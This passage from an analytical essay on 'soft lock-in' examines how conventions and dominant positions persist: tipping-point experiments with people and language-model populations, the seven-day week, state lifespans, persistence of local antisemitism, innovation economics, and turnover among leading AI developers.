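Finally, a few people may deviate on purpose and keep doing so. In the original example with 20 offices, if one office always uses A, only seven of the other 19 have to deviate at once, and the wait falls from 350,000 periods to about 43,000. With two committed offices, the wait is about 5,800 periods, and with five it is 28.

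### Tipping experiments with people and language models

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the effect of committed minorities on 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people earned money if they gave the face the same name and lost money if they didn't. Each participant saw only their own partners' choices, but every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

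The experiment had five pairs of groups. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other. All five smaller minorities failed, including the largest, at 21%. On average, only 6% of the other participants in those groups were using the new name by the end. All five larger minorities succeeded. Those of 25% to 27% won over 72% to 100% of the other participants, and one of 31% won over everybody. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

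A minority well below half can succeed because people remember a limited number of encounters. A model that assumed participants remembered their last 12 or so encounters and chose the name that would have worked best in them predicted 80% of their choices. If confederates are 25% of the people someone meets, there is about a 1.4% chance that most of the last 12 encounters involved the new name. If they are 15%, the chance is only 0.07%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common in everyone else's encounters. When people remember more encounters, such chance majorities are rarer, so a larger minority is needed. But Centola and colleagues predict that a minority well below half would still be enough even if people remembered more than 100 encounters.

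This is good evidence that tipping points exist, since the researchers assigned people to groups at random and varied the size of the minority. It is much weaker evidence that the threshold is 25% elsewhere, and Centola and colleagues say the threshold isn't universal. Participants had used the old name for only a short time and had no files to convert or skills to relearn. The confederates also never gave up, whereas a real minority is worse off for being out of step for as long as the campaign lasts. In the office example, an office that insists on A while everyone else uses B earns 2 instead of 4 in every period.

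Tipping may also begin without a committed minority, because people's preferences drift away from the convention. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* tests a threshold model of this case in a large laboratory experiment. According to the paper, it is difficult to predict when a society will tip because experimental data are lacking.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models. In the basic version, each population consisted of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two random copies each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt included a record of its last few games, but not the fact that it belonged to a population. With ten letters to choose from, populations of each of the four models converged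 on a single letter, and all but the oldest model's did so within 15 rounds.

In the tipping tests, the researchers started every copy on the same letter, out of two, and added committed copies that always chose the other. They used 48 copies for Llama-3-70B and 24 for the other models. The share of committed copies needed to overturn the consensus within the test ranged from 2% (one copy of Llama-3-70B in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B switched from the letter Q to M without any committed copies.

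Data on Llama-3.1-70B help explain this. With no memory of earlier games, the model was about equally likely to choose either letter. After two successful games with Q, however, it switched to M 1.1% of the time, while after two successful games with M it switched to Q only 0.1% of the time. The error rate therefore depends on the current convention, as in the situation Bergin and Lipman described. Testing single copies only on their first choice would not have revealed this.

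Ashery and colleagues used arbitrary letters, random pairings and models from 2023 and 2024, with each population made up of copies of one model. Later models, or populations that mix several, could have very different thresholds. The researchers also report that populations keep a settled convention indefinitely, but a simulation can only show this for as long as it runs. The range of thresholds, from 2% to 67%, is probably the most informative result, because it suggests that a threshold measured for one model is a poor guide to another's. Estimates for human societies also vary widely in the studies that Ashery and colleagues cite, from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to between 30% and 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

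### If AI systems keep the convention

Suppose AI agents, rather than office staff, choose which assistant's format to use. The experiments don't test anything like this, so what follows is inference from the models.

AI agents could interact far more often than people do. If a period is a minute instead of a day, the wait of 350,000 periods shrinks from 960 years to eight months. But the agents might also be more consistent than people. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the expected wait with 20 offices rises to about 88 billion periods, or 168,000 years at one period a minute. In this example, a fivefold fall in the error rate far outweighs a speed-up of more than a thousandfold. Agents that deliberately try alternatives would shorten the wait, and a developer could presumably train them to do so. But some parts of the arrangement may stay slow. If offices sign annual contracts for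 their assistants, the number of messages the agents exchange in the meantime makes little difference to those contracts.

Correlation between people's deviations could matter more than speed or consistency. All the waits so far assume that people deviate independently. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) argues that the standard results can be unrealistic when groups act together. If the 20 offices belong to four groups of five, and each group has a 5% chance of switching as a block in any period, two groups switching in the same period are enough to tip the rest. The expected wait falls from 350,000 periods to about 71.

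Copies of one AI model are an extreme case, since a single update could change all of them at once. If the supplier updates the model twice a year and each update has a 1% chance of ending the convention, the half-life is about 34 years, whether there are 20 copies or a billion. With three equally large suppliers, one supplier's update changes only a third of the agents, less than the 40% the example requires. A market with several AI suppliers could therefore keep a shared convention for longer than a monopoly would.

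An update can also preserve a convention. If each update had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the convention, it would have a 98% chance of lasting a thousand years, assuming nothing else disturbed it. A developer might aim for this just because customers complain when familiar behaviour changes, and the lock-in would still be soft. It would become hard if the developer used updates to stop the agents from working with a rival's format.

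## What has lasted for a thousand years without enforcement?

Simple models of conventions leave out wars, new religions and governments that want to remake society. Any thousand years of history contains all of these, so arrangements that have lasted that long are useful evidence. But an arrangement's age is weak evidence of soft lock-in unless we also know whether anyone was enforcing it, and rulers or priests have backed most very old institutions at some point.

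### The seven-day week

The seven-day week is probably the best candidate. It comes from Judaism, in which the seventh day is the Sabbath. By the middle of the second century it was customary in the Roman world, and the Christian writer Justin Martyr described services on the Day of the Sun. The Romans also had an eight-day market week, which they had adopted from the Etruscans by the sixth century BCE, and for a time they used both. The emperor Constantine made the seven-day week official only in 321, after people had been using it for generations, and it has lasted another 1,700 years since then.

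During that time, two governments tried to replace the seven-day week and failed. In 1793, revolutionary France introduced a calendar with three ten-day weeks in each month. The government wanted people to rest on the tenth day, the *décadi*, which gave workers about 36 regular rest days a year instead of 52. It later promoted republican festivals on the *décadi* as a substitute for Sunday worship, and a law of 1798 ordered shops to close that day. Many people kept Sunday anyway. Napoleon gave officials their Sundays back in 1802 and abolished the calendar a few years later.

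In 1929 the Soviet government put factories and offices on a continuous five-day week, in which each worker had one of the five days off and the machines never stopped. Workers got about 72 rest days a year, more than under the seven-day week, but two friends with randomly assigned days off had only a one in five chance of sharing them. In 1931 the government moved most workplaces to a six-day week with a common day off, and in 1940 it brought back the seven-day week. Returning was easy because collective farms had never adopted the five-day week and people had kept using the seven-day week for everything except work schedules.

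The seven-day week survived French and Soviet attempts to replace it, which is good evidence that it doesn't need a state to keep it going. This is weaker evidence that people would have refused something better, because the French week meant less rest and the Soviet one kept families and friends apart. Each experiment also ended within about twelve years, when most adults could still remember the old week.

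The week is mostly an example of soft lock-in, but it has had some enforcement. Jewish and Christian authorities commanded a weekly day of rest, and many governments have closed shops on Sundays or set working hours by the week. These rules protect the day of rest more than the week's seven-day length, but an eight-day schedule would repeatedly conflict with them.

The names of the days are a purer case. Romans had named a day after the god Saturn by the second century, and English speakers still do, long after people stopped worshipping him. No law requires it, and an alternative is workable, since Portuguese speakers number most of their weekdays. But hardly anyone would gain from a change, as with the direction in which clocks run. The clearest examples of very long soft lock-in may all be conventions that few people would benefit from changing.

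### Two cases with a sponsor

Chinese governments chose officials by written examination from about 605 until the court abolished the system in 1905. Nobody had to sit the examinations, and most men never did, but families had their sons study the classics for years because office brought income and rank. To that extent the system relied on voluntary choices. But only the state could grant offices, and habit was not enough to sustain the examinations once the state stopped rewarding the old syllabus.

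China's civil service examinations were closer to soft lock-in for rulers than for candidates. For candidates, the state controlled the only route of this kind into office. Nobody forced a new dynasty to keep the examinations, but rulers usually found it more useful to continue them. The Mongols did without them for decades before bringing them back in 1315.

Sweden's Lutheran church shows what can happen when an institution outlasts its enforcement. Christianity has been the country's main religion for about nine hundred years. Until the early 1950s, Swedes who wanted to leave the state church had to join another approved religious community. After that they could leave without joining another, but most didn't. More than four in five still belonged in 2000, when the church separated from the state, partly because the church automatically enrolled its members' children until 1996. By the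 early 2020s, the share had fallen to little more than half. If that pace continued, the share would halve about every 35 years.

This is one country during a period when religion was declining across much of Europe, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ending enforcement. Still, not all nine hundred years are evidence for soft lock-in, because enforcement ended only about seventy years ago. Membership has already fallen substantially since then.

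### How long do empires and states last?

Large samples are better than single cases for estimating hazard rates, and the best samples are of rulers, empires and states. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, examined the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911. Reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, however long the emperor had already ruled. The office of emperor lasted more than two thousand years, so a prediction of its lifespan based on the turnover of emperors would have been at least 200 times too short.

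Empires also seem to end at a constant rate. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires from a period of more than three millennia and found that their lifespans fit an exponential distribution, which is what a constant rate would produce.

Suppose the average lifespan is 200 years, close to the average of 201 that an analysis of historical crises found for polities, according to an account on the website Resilience. A constant hazard would then be 0.5% a year, giving a half-life of about 139 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. Of 41 empires, we would expect only about two to last more than 600 years and probably none to reach a thousand. We therefore can't learn much from a sample of this size about whether the hazard is still constant at those ages, which an extrapolation to a thousand years assumes.

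In a larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found instead that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. Their main sample had 324 premodern states, and Resilience reports a similar result for 291 polities in a second database. In humans, by contrast, the risk of death keeps rising with age. According to *The vulnerability of aging states*, the levelling off of risk allows some states to last for millennia.

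The two patterns give very different forecasts. If the annual hazard is a constant 0.5%, about 37% of states reach the age of 200 and 0.7% reach a thousand. If it instead rises evenly from 0.2% to 0.8% over two centuries and then stays there, about 37% still reach 200, but only 0.06% reach a thousand. (These figures are invented, and only the shapes come from the two studies.)

Neither study found that the hazard falls with age, as it would if entrenchment compounded. The rise that Scheffer and colleagues found is striking because fragile states collapse early, which by itself should lower the measured risk among older states. However, states that collapsed within a few years may have left too few records to be included in a database. If so, the measured risk for young states is too low, and part of the rise isn't real.

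The reasons for the rise are also uncertain. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth as possible causes. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and one of the researchers, argues that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they bring it down.

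All of these states had armies and courts, so the figures mostly describe how long enforced arrangements last. Unenforced ones aren't necessarily more fragile, because a conqueror has good reasons to remove a ruler but very few to change the length of the week. The rate at which states end is probably a poor guide to how long conventions that threaten nobody will last, but a better guide for a dominant AI supplier whose position rivals and governments would like to take.

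### A trace across six centuries

In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth studied whether medieval attitudes left a trace in twentieth-century Germany. When the Black Death arrived in 1348–50, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells, and in some towns they murdered the Jewish population. Voigtländer and Voth compared these towns with those that had no pogrom, looking at the period after the First World War, when hostility to Jews rose across the country. Their main sample is 325 towns that had Jewish communities in both periods, of which 235 had a pogrom during the plague.

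| | No pogrom in 1348–50 | Pogrom in 1348–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a violent attack on Jews in the 1920s | 1.1% (1 of 88) | 8.2% (19 of 232) |
| Nazi vote in May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Deportations per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Towns where attackers damaged or destroyed a synagogue in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

In the 1920s, only 19 of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom had an attack, compared with 1 of the 88 towns without one. Attacks were therefore about seven times as common in towns with a medieval pogrom, but one more attack among the 88 would have halved that ratio. On an index that combines six measures of twentieth-century anti-Semitism, towns with a medieval pogrom scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. That difference is detectable but leaves most of the variation between towns unexplained. The link between medieval pogroms and Nazi votes had also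 disappeared by 1933, when the party was drawing mass support everywhere.

The difference probably reflects a local attitude older than the pogroms, since towns that had one during the plague had already seen about 1.5 times as many attacks as other towns before it. The attitude survived even though Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and didn't return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. Voigtländer and Voth think that parents passed it on in small towns where few outsiders settled. Institutions also helped. Churches displayed anti-Jewish sculptures, and the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a 1337 attack on its Jews every year until 1968.

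The places where the link faded support this explanation. In cities of the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading alliance, a pogrom in 1349 predicts almost nothing about antisemitism in the twentieth century. The link is also weaker in southern cities that were open to trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750, mostly through migration. However, geographically isolated towns showed no more persistence than others, which fits the explanation less well.

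Voigtländer and Voth estimate that newcomers made up about 2% of a town's population per generation before 1820, and they assume 10% afterwards. On those figures, more than half of the people in a typical town in 1920 had ancestors who lived there in 1350. Over a thousand years, with thirty-year generations, the same calculation leaves about 51% of the population with local ancestry if newcomers make up 2% per generation, and about 3% if they make up 10%. A trace that depends on families staying in one place would therefore fade much faster in a mobile society.

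Saumitra Jha's 2008 study, which Voigtländer and Voth cite, found that Indian trading ports with a history of peaceful cooperation between Hindus and Muslims had less violent conflict between 1850 and 1950, and again in 2002. Like the German case, it compares places, so it can show that one town differs from another because of the past, but not that attitudes in general stayed the same. Voigtländer and Voth point out that attitudes to homosexuality and working women have changed radically since the 1960s.

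### Are the traces real?

Neighbouring towns resemble each other in religion, wealth and much else, so 320 towns provide fewer than 320 independent observations. If they formed 32 districts of ten identical towns, there would be only 32 independent observations, and the true standard error would be about three times the usual estimate. Two unrelated variables can therefore seem strongly connected just because both happen to be high in the same region.

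The economic historian Morgan Kelly made this criticism of persistence research in a working paper, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). He generated random maps in which nearby places had similar values, and found that one map often seemed to explain another with very high statistical significance. He then re-examined more than twenty published studies. In many of them, random noise with a spatial pattern predicted the modern outcome about as well as the historical variable did. Timothy Conley and Kelly published a later version in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025.

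One reply is to compare nearby places, because a broad regional pattern should affect them similarly. Voigtländer and Voth had already done this in 2012, matching towns with the two nearest towns that had the opposite history, typically about 20 miles away. With this matching, the estimated effect of a medieval pogrom on the chance of an attack in the 1920s was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 in their ordinary regression. If regional differences had produced the whole result, the estimate should have shrunk.

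The matching doesn't fully solve the problem, because it still relies on the same 88 towns without a pogrom, only one of which had an attack. If the 20 attacks of the 1920s had fallen at random on the 320 towns, there would have been about a 1.2% chance of at most one hitting those 88. But violence spreads between neighbouring places, so such a lopsided outcome is more likely than that. The ordinary regression allows for correlation within counties but not between them, and its result would no longer be significant at the 5% level if the true standard error were 40% larger than the estimate.

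The other measures give similar results, which makes pure chance less likely, but they cover the same places, so they aren't fully independent. The German trace is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. Kelly's criticism applies more strongly to the finding that the trace vanished in Hanseatic cities, because those cities are concentrated in the north and may differ from the rest of Germany for many other reasons.

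Even a perfect correction for spatial correlation would not remove publication bias. Researchers and journals have more reason to publish a surprising link across six centuries than a failure to find one. We can't use the published links to estimate how often traces last unless we also know how many historical differences researchers checked and found had disappeared.

### The conventions we no longer notice

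Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. It affects the seven-day week more than any of the samples above, because we chose to examine the week for having survived. The Roman eight-day week lasted at least eight centuries before it disappeared, and few people now think about it. Ancient Egypt's ten-day week is also gone. When people need a common standard, one of the candidates is likely to win, so the survival of some week is weak evidence that the seven-day week was bound to survive.

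To see how much the bias can matter, suppose we had picked the seven-day week in 321, without knowing its future, and followed it until now. If its chance of ending were a constant 0.18% a year, it would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long, so we could reasonably rule out a much higher annual chance. At 0.18%, it would have about a 17% chance of lasting another thousand years.

But suppose instead that we picked the week today because it was the only survivor of 1,000 similar conventions from Constantine's time. A constant hazard of 0.4% a year would then fit the facts, because about one in 1,000 would have survived by luck. At that rate, the week would have less than a 2% chance of lasting another thousand years. It may be more durable than this, but we can't tell how much more from its age alone.

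A better test would start from a list of conventions in use at some past date, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many remain. It would also record who enforced each one and when they stopped. The databases of states come closer to this than any collection of famous survivors, but they cover arrangements backed by armies. For calendars, customs and other unenforced conventions, we know from history that lasting more than a thousand years is possible, but not how common it is.

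The record is also too short to support claims about much longer periods. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so historians have no written evidence of how any convention fares over ten thousand years, let alone a million. Over recorded history, a constant 0.01% chance of ending each year would look almost the same as a chance that falls towards zero. Over a million years, the constant chance would make survival practically impossible, while the falling one could make it likely.

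## Does innovation displace incumbents, and would AI make it happen sooner?

The direction of clocks and the length of the week have lasted partly because nobody could make much money by replacing them. A dominant company is easier to displace, since anyone who invents something better can hope to take its customers. In 1942, the economist Joseph Schumpeter called this kind of displacement creative destruction. His examples in *Creative Destruction* include the change from charcoal furnaces to modern ones and from the mail coach to the aeroplane.

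Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned the idea into a mathematical model of growth in 1992. Each innovator improves on the last one's product, takes over the market and collects the profits until somebody else does the same. If the profits are $\Pi$ a year, the interest rate is $i$, and the leader's hazard rate is $h$, the leading position is worth

$$V = \frac{\Pi}{i + h}.$$

With profits of 100 a year and an interest rate of 5%, the leading position is worth 1,000 if the chance of losing it is 5% a year, but only 200 if the chance is 45%. Creative destruction therefore partly limits itself, because people spend less on winning a lead they expect to lose quickly. Turnover can become much faster only if research becomes cheaper or more productive, or if the profits grow, and AI could plausibly cause all three.

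### Who gains more from the next invention?

Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a monopolist has less reason to invent than an outsider. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its product, and a new product would earn 150 but make the old one worthless. The monopolist would gain only 50 from inventing it, because it would lose the 100 it already earns, while an outsider would gain the full 150. Economists call this the replacement effect.

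Outsiders also gain more than a monopolist does from small improvements. Suppose customers buy $100 - p$ units at price $p$, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. An invention that cuts the cost to 50 raises the monopolist's profit to 625, a gain of 225. If competing firms instead sold 40 units at their cost of 60, an outside inventor could charge them a royalty of 10 a unit and earn 400.

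Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything in its market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in 1982. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for a permanent patent, and whoever spends more on research wins it. Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) likens this to an auction. Suppose the new product doesn't make the old one worthless, so the two firms would compete and earn 40 each if the entrant won. The incumbent would pay up to 110 to keep the entrant out, while the entrant would pay at most 40 to get in.

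| | Profit with the invention | Profit without it | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's incumbent | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Arrow's outsider | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| Gilbert and Newbery's entrant | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The results differ mainly because the models assume different outcomes for an incumbent that does nothing. In Arrow's model, it keeps earning 100, while in Gilbert and Newbery's, it loses 60 of that to a rival. More generally, the incumbent outbids the entrant whenever a monopoly would earn more than two competing firms combined (here, 150 against 80).

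If the new product does make the old one worthless, the threat of a rival inventing it can raise the incumbent's incentive to the entrant's level but no higher. Let $q$ be the chance that a rival will invent the product if the incumbent doesn't. The incumbent then gains $150 - 100(1-q)$ by inventing the product, which rises from 50 when no rival would invent it to 150 when a rival certainly would.

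Gilbert and Newbery's result also depends on the incumbent being able to guarantee success by spending enough on research. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) argues that the incumbent invests less than a challenger if spending more only improves the odds of success. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. Gilbert accepts this for inventions that make the old technology obsolete, but notes that it can fail when the old product remains a close substitute. In some plausible examples of this, the incumbent invests more than twice as much as a potential entrant.

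Cozzi (2007), in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D*, argues that in standard models of creative destruction, the replacement effect does not discourage incumbents from doing research. If many firms are doing research, the incumbent's product will become obsolete just as soon whether or not the incumbent joins in, so the incumbent has as much reason to do research as any other firm. This would help explain why incumbents innovate a lot.

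Applied to soft lock-in, these models suggest that innovation threatens a leader most when it makes the leader's existing product worthless and nobody can be sure who will achieve it first. The leader is more likely to make modest improvements itself, or at least to gain control of them.

### Buying the challenger

An incumbent that loses a patent race can still keep its market by buying the patent from the winner. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, shows that if firms can sell patents, entrants who are better at research always win the race. But in the example above, the patent is worth 40 to the entrant and 110 to the incumbent, so both would gain if the entrant sold it to the incumbent for, say, 75.

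Some incumbents buy a start-up's unfinished product with no intention of completing it. Suppose an incumbent earns 100, and a start-up needs to spend another 20 to complete a competing product, after which each would earn 40. If the incumbent owned the product, completing it would raise its profit only to 110, which doesn't justify spending the 20. But it would pay up to 60 for the start-up to keep its own profit from falling to 40, and the start-up expects to earn only 20 by carrying on, after the remaining spending. Both are better off if the incumbent buys the start-up for between 20 and 60 and stops the project.

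Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found evidence that some drug companies buy rivals to shelve their products. Acquirers were less likely to continue developing a drug if it overlapped with their own products, especially when they faced little other competition. They estimated that between 5% and 7% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions" of this kind. That estimate leaves out acquisitions that keep the incumbent in place while the product's development continues. Shelving a rival's product is closer to hard lock-in than to soft lock-in.

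Habit and switching costs can protect an incumbent without any purchase. Shapiro (2012) argues in *Competition and Innovation* that firms have little incentive to innovate if customers won't switch to whoever offers them more. Arrow's outsider gains 150 only if it wins all the customers. If just one in five is willing to switch, it gains about 30, which is less than the 50 the incumbent would gain by upgrading its own customers. Soft lock-in therefore reduces outsiders' incentive to innovate before any challenger appears, which weakens one of the main forces that could end the lock-in.

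### How often do leaders lose their place?

New firms made up about 12% of all American firms in the late 1980s, but only about 8% in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates link this decline to several other changes, including rising market concentration and slower movement of jobs between firms. They think the main cause is that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to the rest. Applications to start businesses jumped in 2020 and stayed well above their earlier level for years, though many applicants never hire anyone.

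Entry rates are a rough guide at best, because most new firms are businesses like restaurants and builders, which were never going to displace a market leader. In a 2020 study of market leaders, James Bessen and colleagues found that the largest firms in American industries became more likely to lose their positions from the 1970s to the 1990s, then much less likely after about 2000. Leaders that spent heavily on their own software were particularly secure. This correlation could arise because successful firms can afford more software, but it is some evidence that a new technology can strengthen existing leaders.

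American businesses didn't cut back on research over these decades, so displacement seems to have slowed while innovation continued. This is compatible with the evidence that competition encourages innovation, because firms that fear displacement can innovate energetically and avoid being displaced as a result. Shapiro regards that evidence as strong, while Gilbert is more cautious but finds some support for the effect in the case of new products.

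A concentrated market doesn't prove that creative destruction has stopped, either. As Shapiro points out, a very successful innovator may take most of a market, however hard firms competed for it. To tell whether innovation still displaces incumbents, we have to look at whether the same firm wins again the next time.

### Seventeen changes of lead in AI

AI models have displaced one another unusually quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests of language models into one score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed another 17 times by mid-2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's, by OpenAI's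 o1, lasted a little over three months.

However, these figures count every change in the leading model, including when a firm overtakes its own. Epoch AI lists the reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) that set new records from September 2024 onwards. OpenAI made four of the first five. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later. Across those five models, the lead changed four times but moved between firms only twice, and the second move returned it to OpenAI.

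The ranking of countries has changed even less. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and never by less than four.

The seven-week figure is therefore good evidence that a few leading firms are competing hard with one another, but it does little to show that outsiders are displacing them. It also doesn't directly measure customer losses, because the index tracks what a model can do and not how many people use it, and a firm can lose the technical lead for seven weeks while keeping all its contracts.

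Open-weight models are better evidence that the leaders are vulnerable. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the developer's help. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones. At the frontier's longer-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, so the lag depends somewhat on how it is measured.

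Other measures also put open-weight models months rather than years behind closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but scored 51 against 60 for the best closed model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

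A town hall that is unhappy with its supplier could therefore switch to a free model that is perhaps half a year out of date, which is probably a decent alternative for ranking planning applications. This limits how badly a supplier can treat its customers, but few will switch if the supplier treats them reasonably well and moving ten years of case files is a nuisance. The alternative also lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying to train models and give them away.

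### Would AI help challengers or leaders?

AI could help challengers by making products cheaper to build. A start-up that once needed fifty programmers to rival an established accounting program might need five. But the established firm can use the same tools, so whether AI speeds up displacement depends on which of them gains more.

Gilbert's review suggests that whether innovation displaces incumbents depends on the kind of innovation. He finds modest support for the view that large firms profit more from improvements to their own production, because they apply each improvement to more output. For example, an AI system that costs $50,000 to install and saves $1 per unit is worth installing for a firm that sells a million units, but not for one that sells ten thousand. Gilbert finds little evidence that monopoly or high concentration encourages new products. AI might therefore help incumbents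 if it mostly cuts costs, and entrants if it makes new kinds of product possible.

The effect on AI developers themselves depends partly on how much past research contributes to future research. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts two extremes. If past research has no effect on the chance of a discovery today, no firm can pull ahead, and all compete hard until one succeeds. If past research counts and its results are certain, even a tiny lead can be enough to win, because rivals give up once they see that they can't catch up.

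Automated AI research would probably make past research a bigger advantage, since a developer could use its best model to build the next one. A leader could also keep that model to itself for a while and let rivals use only an older version. But discoveries would still be uncertain, so followers could still overtake the leader. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader relies on its accumulated knowledge and spends less, while a follower spends more to catch up. As I read it, AI competition so far is consistent with either leaders staying ahead or followers overtaking them.

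The number of leading firms may depend more on the cost of staying at the frontier than on any of this. If an industry earns 10 billion before research costs, and each firm must spend 3 billion on research to keep up, it can support at most three equal firms. A newcomer may replace one of them, but there will still be only three. AI could make a given piece of research cheaper without changing this number, if the firms respond by doing more research.

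### Years or product generations?

Faster innovation shortens entrenchment if each new generation of products is as likely to displace the leader as before. But a leader that can also use AI to defend itself may survive more generations. The table shows how the two effects combine.

| Time between generations | Chance of displacement per generation | Half-life in generations | Half-life in years |
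|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 6.6 | 33 |
| 6 months | 10% | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 1% | 69 | 34 |
| 6 months | 0.035% | about 2,000 | about 1,000 |

In the second row, innovation is ten times faster and nothing else changes, so the leader survives a tenth as many years but the same number of generations. In the third row, the leader is also a tenth as likely to be displaced in each generation, perhaps because it can copy any improvement before its customers leave, and its half-life in years returns to its original value. Faster innovation shortens entrenchment only if the chance of displacement per generation falls by a smaller factor than the pace of innovation rises.

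Rapid innovation would still make it hard for a firm to lead for a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the firm's chance of being displaced in each generation of technology would have to be about 1 in 290 if generations last five years, 1 in 2,900 if they last six months, and 1 in 11,000 if they last seven weeks. It is hard to see how any firm could be that secure without blocking its rivals, at least while important things remain to be invented.

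However, the chance of displacement per generation may fall because the steps between generations are getting smaller. The Decoder reports that since GPT-4, gains from one leading model to the next have become more frequent but smaller. At 14 index points a year and about seven weeks per leader, the average step is only about 2 points. Counting each step as a generation makes the leading firms look more resilient than they are, since surviving five small steps may be no harder than surviving one large one.

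Short leads also give customers less reason to switch. Suppose a rival's model is worth an extra 1,000 a week to the town hall, and moving to it would cost 20,000. Switching is worthwhile if the rival will stay ahead for a year, because the town hall gains 52,000. But if the present supplier will catch up in seven weeks, the gain is only 7,000, and the town hall should wait. Customers can therefore become less likely to switch when suppliers overtake each other more often. This would change if AI made switching much cheaper, for example by converting the old case files automatically. If switching cost less than 7,000, even a seven-week lead would justify it.

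An arrangement in which a few suppliers make most people's decisions could last even if the suppliers themselves change quickly, just as Stephenson's railway gauge outlasted the steam engine. New AI models may have to read their predecessors' files and fit the office routines built around those models. If so, replacing models faster would displace suppliers sooner but give people no more reason to take back the decisions they have delegated.

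## Does concentrated influence compound or fall back towards the average?

An AI supplier that loses its technical lead may still have more money, data and customers than its rivals, which makes the next lead easier to win. This is cumulative advantage, in which having more now makes it easier to gain more later. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), arguing that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, and that the credit brings them money and colleagues for further work.

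The opposite of compounding is mean reversion, in which unusually large or small positions tend to move back towards the average. Both can happen at once. For example, a rich family may earn better returns than a poor one and still lose its fortune within three generations.

### Three growth laws

Suppose two AI developers differ only in size, meaning the amount of whatever they reinvest in order to grow, such as computing power. The leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1. Each grows at the rate

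$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^p,$$

where $x$ is its size, $k$ is a constant, and $p$ sets how strongly growth depends on size. Growth is proportional to the square root of size if $p$ is ½, to size itself if $p$ is 1, and to size squared if $p$ is 2. The table shows the leader's size divided by the follower's at different stages.

| Follower's size | Square-root growth | Proportional growth | Squared growth |
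|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 11 |

The leader always adds more than the follower in absolute terms. Even with square-root growth, the gap widens from 0.1 to about 0.31 by the time the follower has grown tenfold. But the follower grows by a larger percentage, so the ratio of leader to follower falls towards 1.

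With squared growth, $1/x$ falls at the constant rate $k$, so the leader's size becomes infinite when $kt = 1/1.1$. By then the follower has grown to only $1/(1 - 1/1.1) = 11$ times its starting size. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model stops applying once chips, energy or something else runs short.

The follower also reaches every size the leader did, after a fixed delay. With squared growth, its size would become infinite only 10% later than the leader's. If both developers run into the same limit, the follower therefore catches up soon after the leader reaches it. In this model, a small lead is decisive only if the leader uses the brief period when it is far ahead to stop the follower, which would be hardening.

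### Which law do claims about AI assume?

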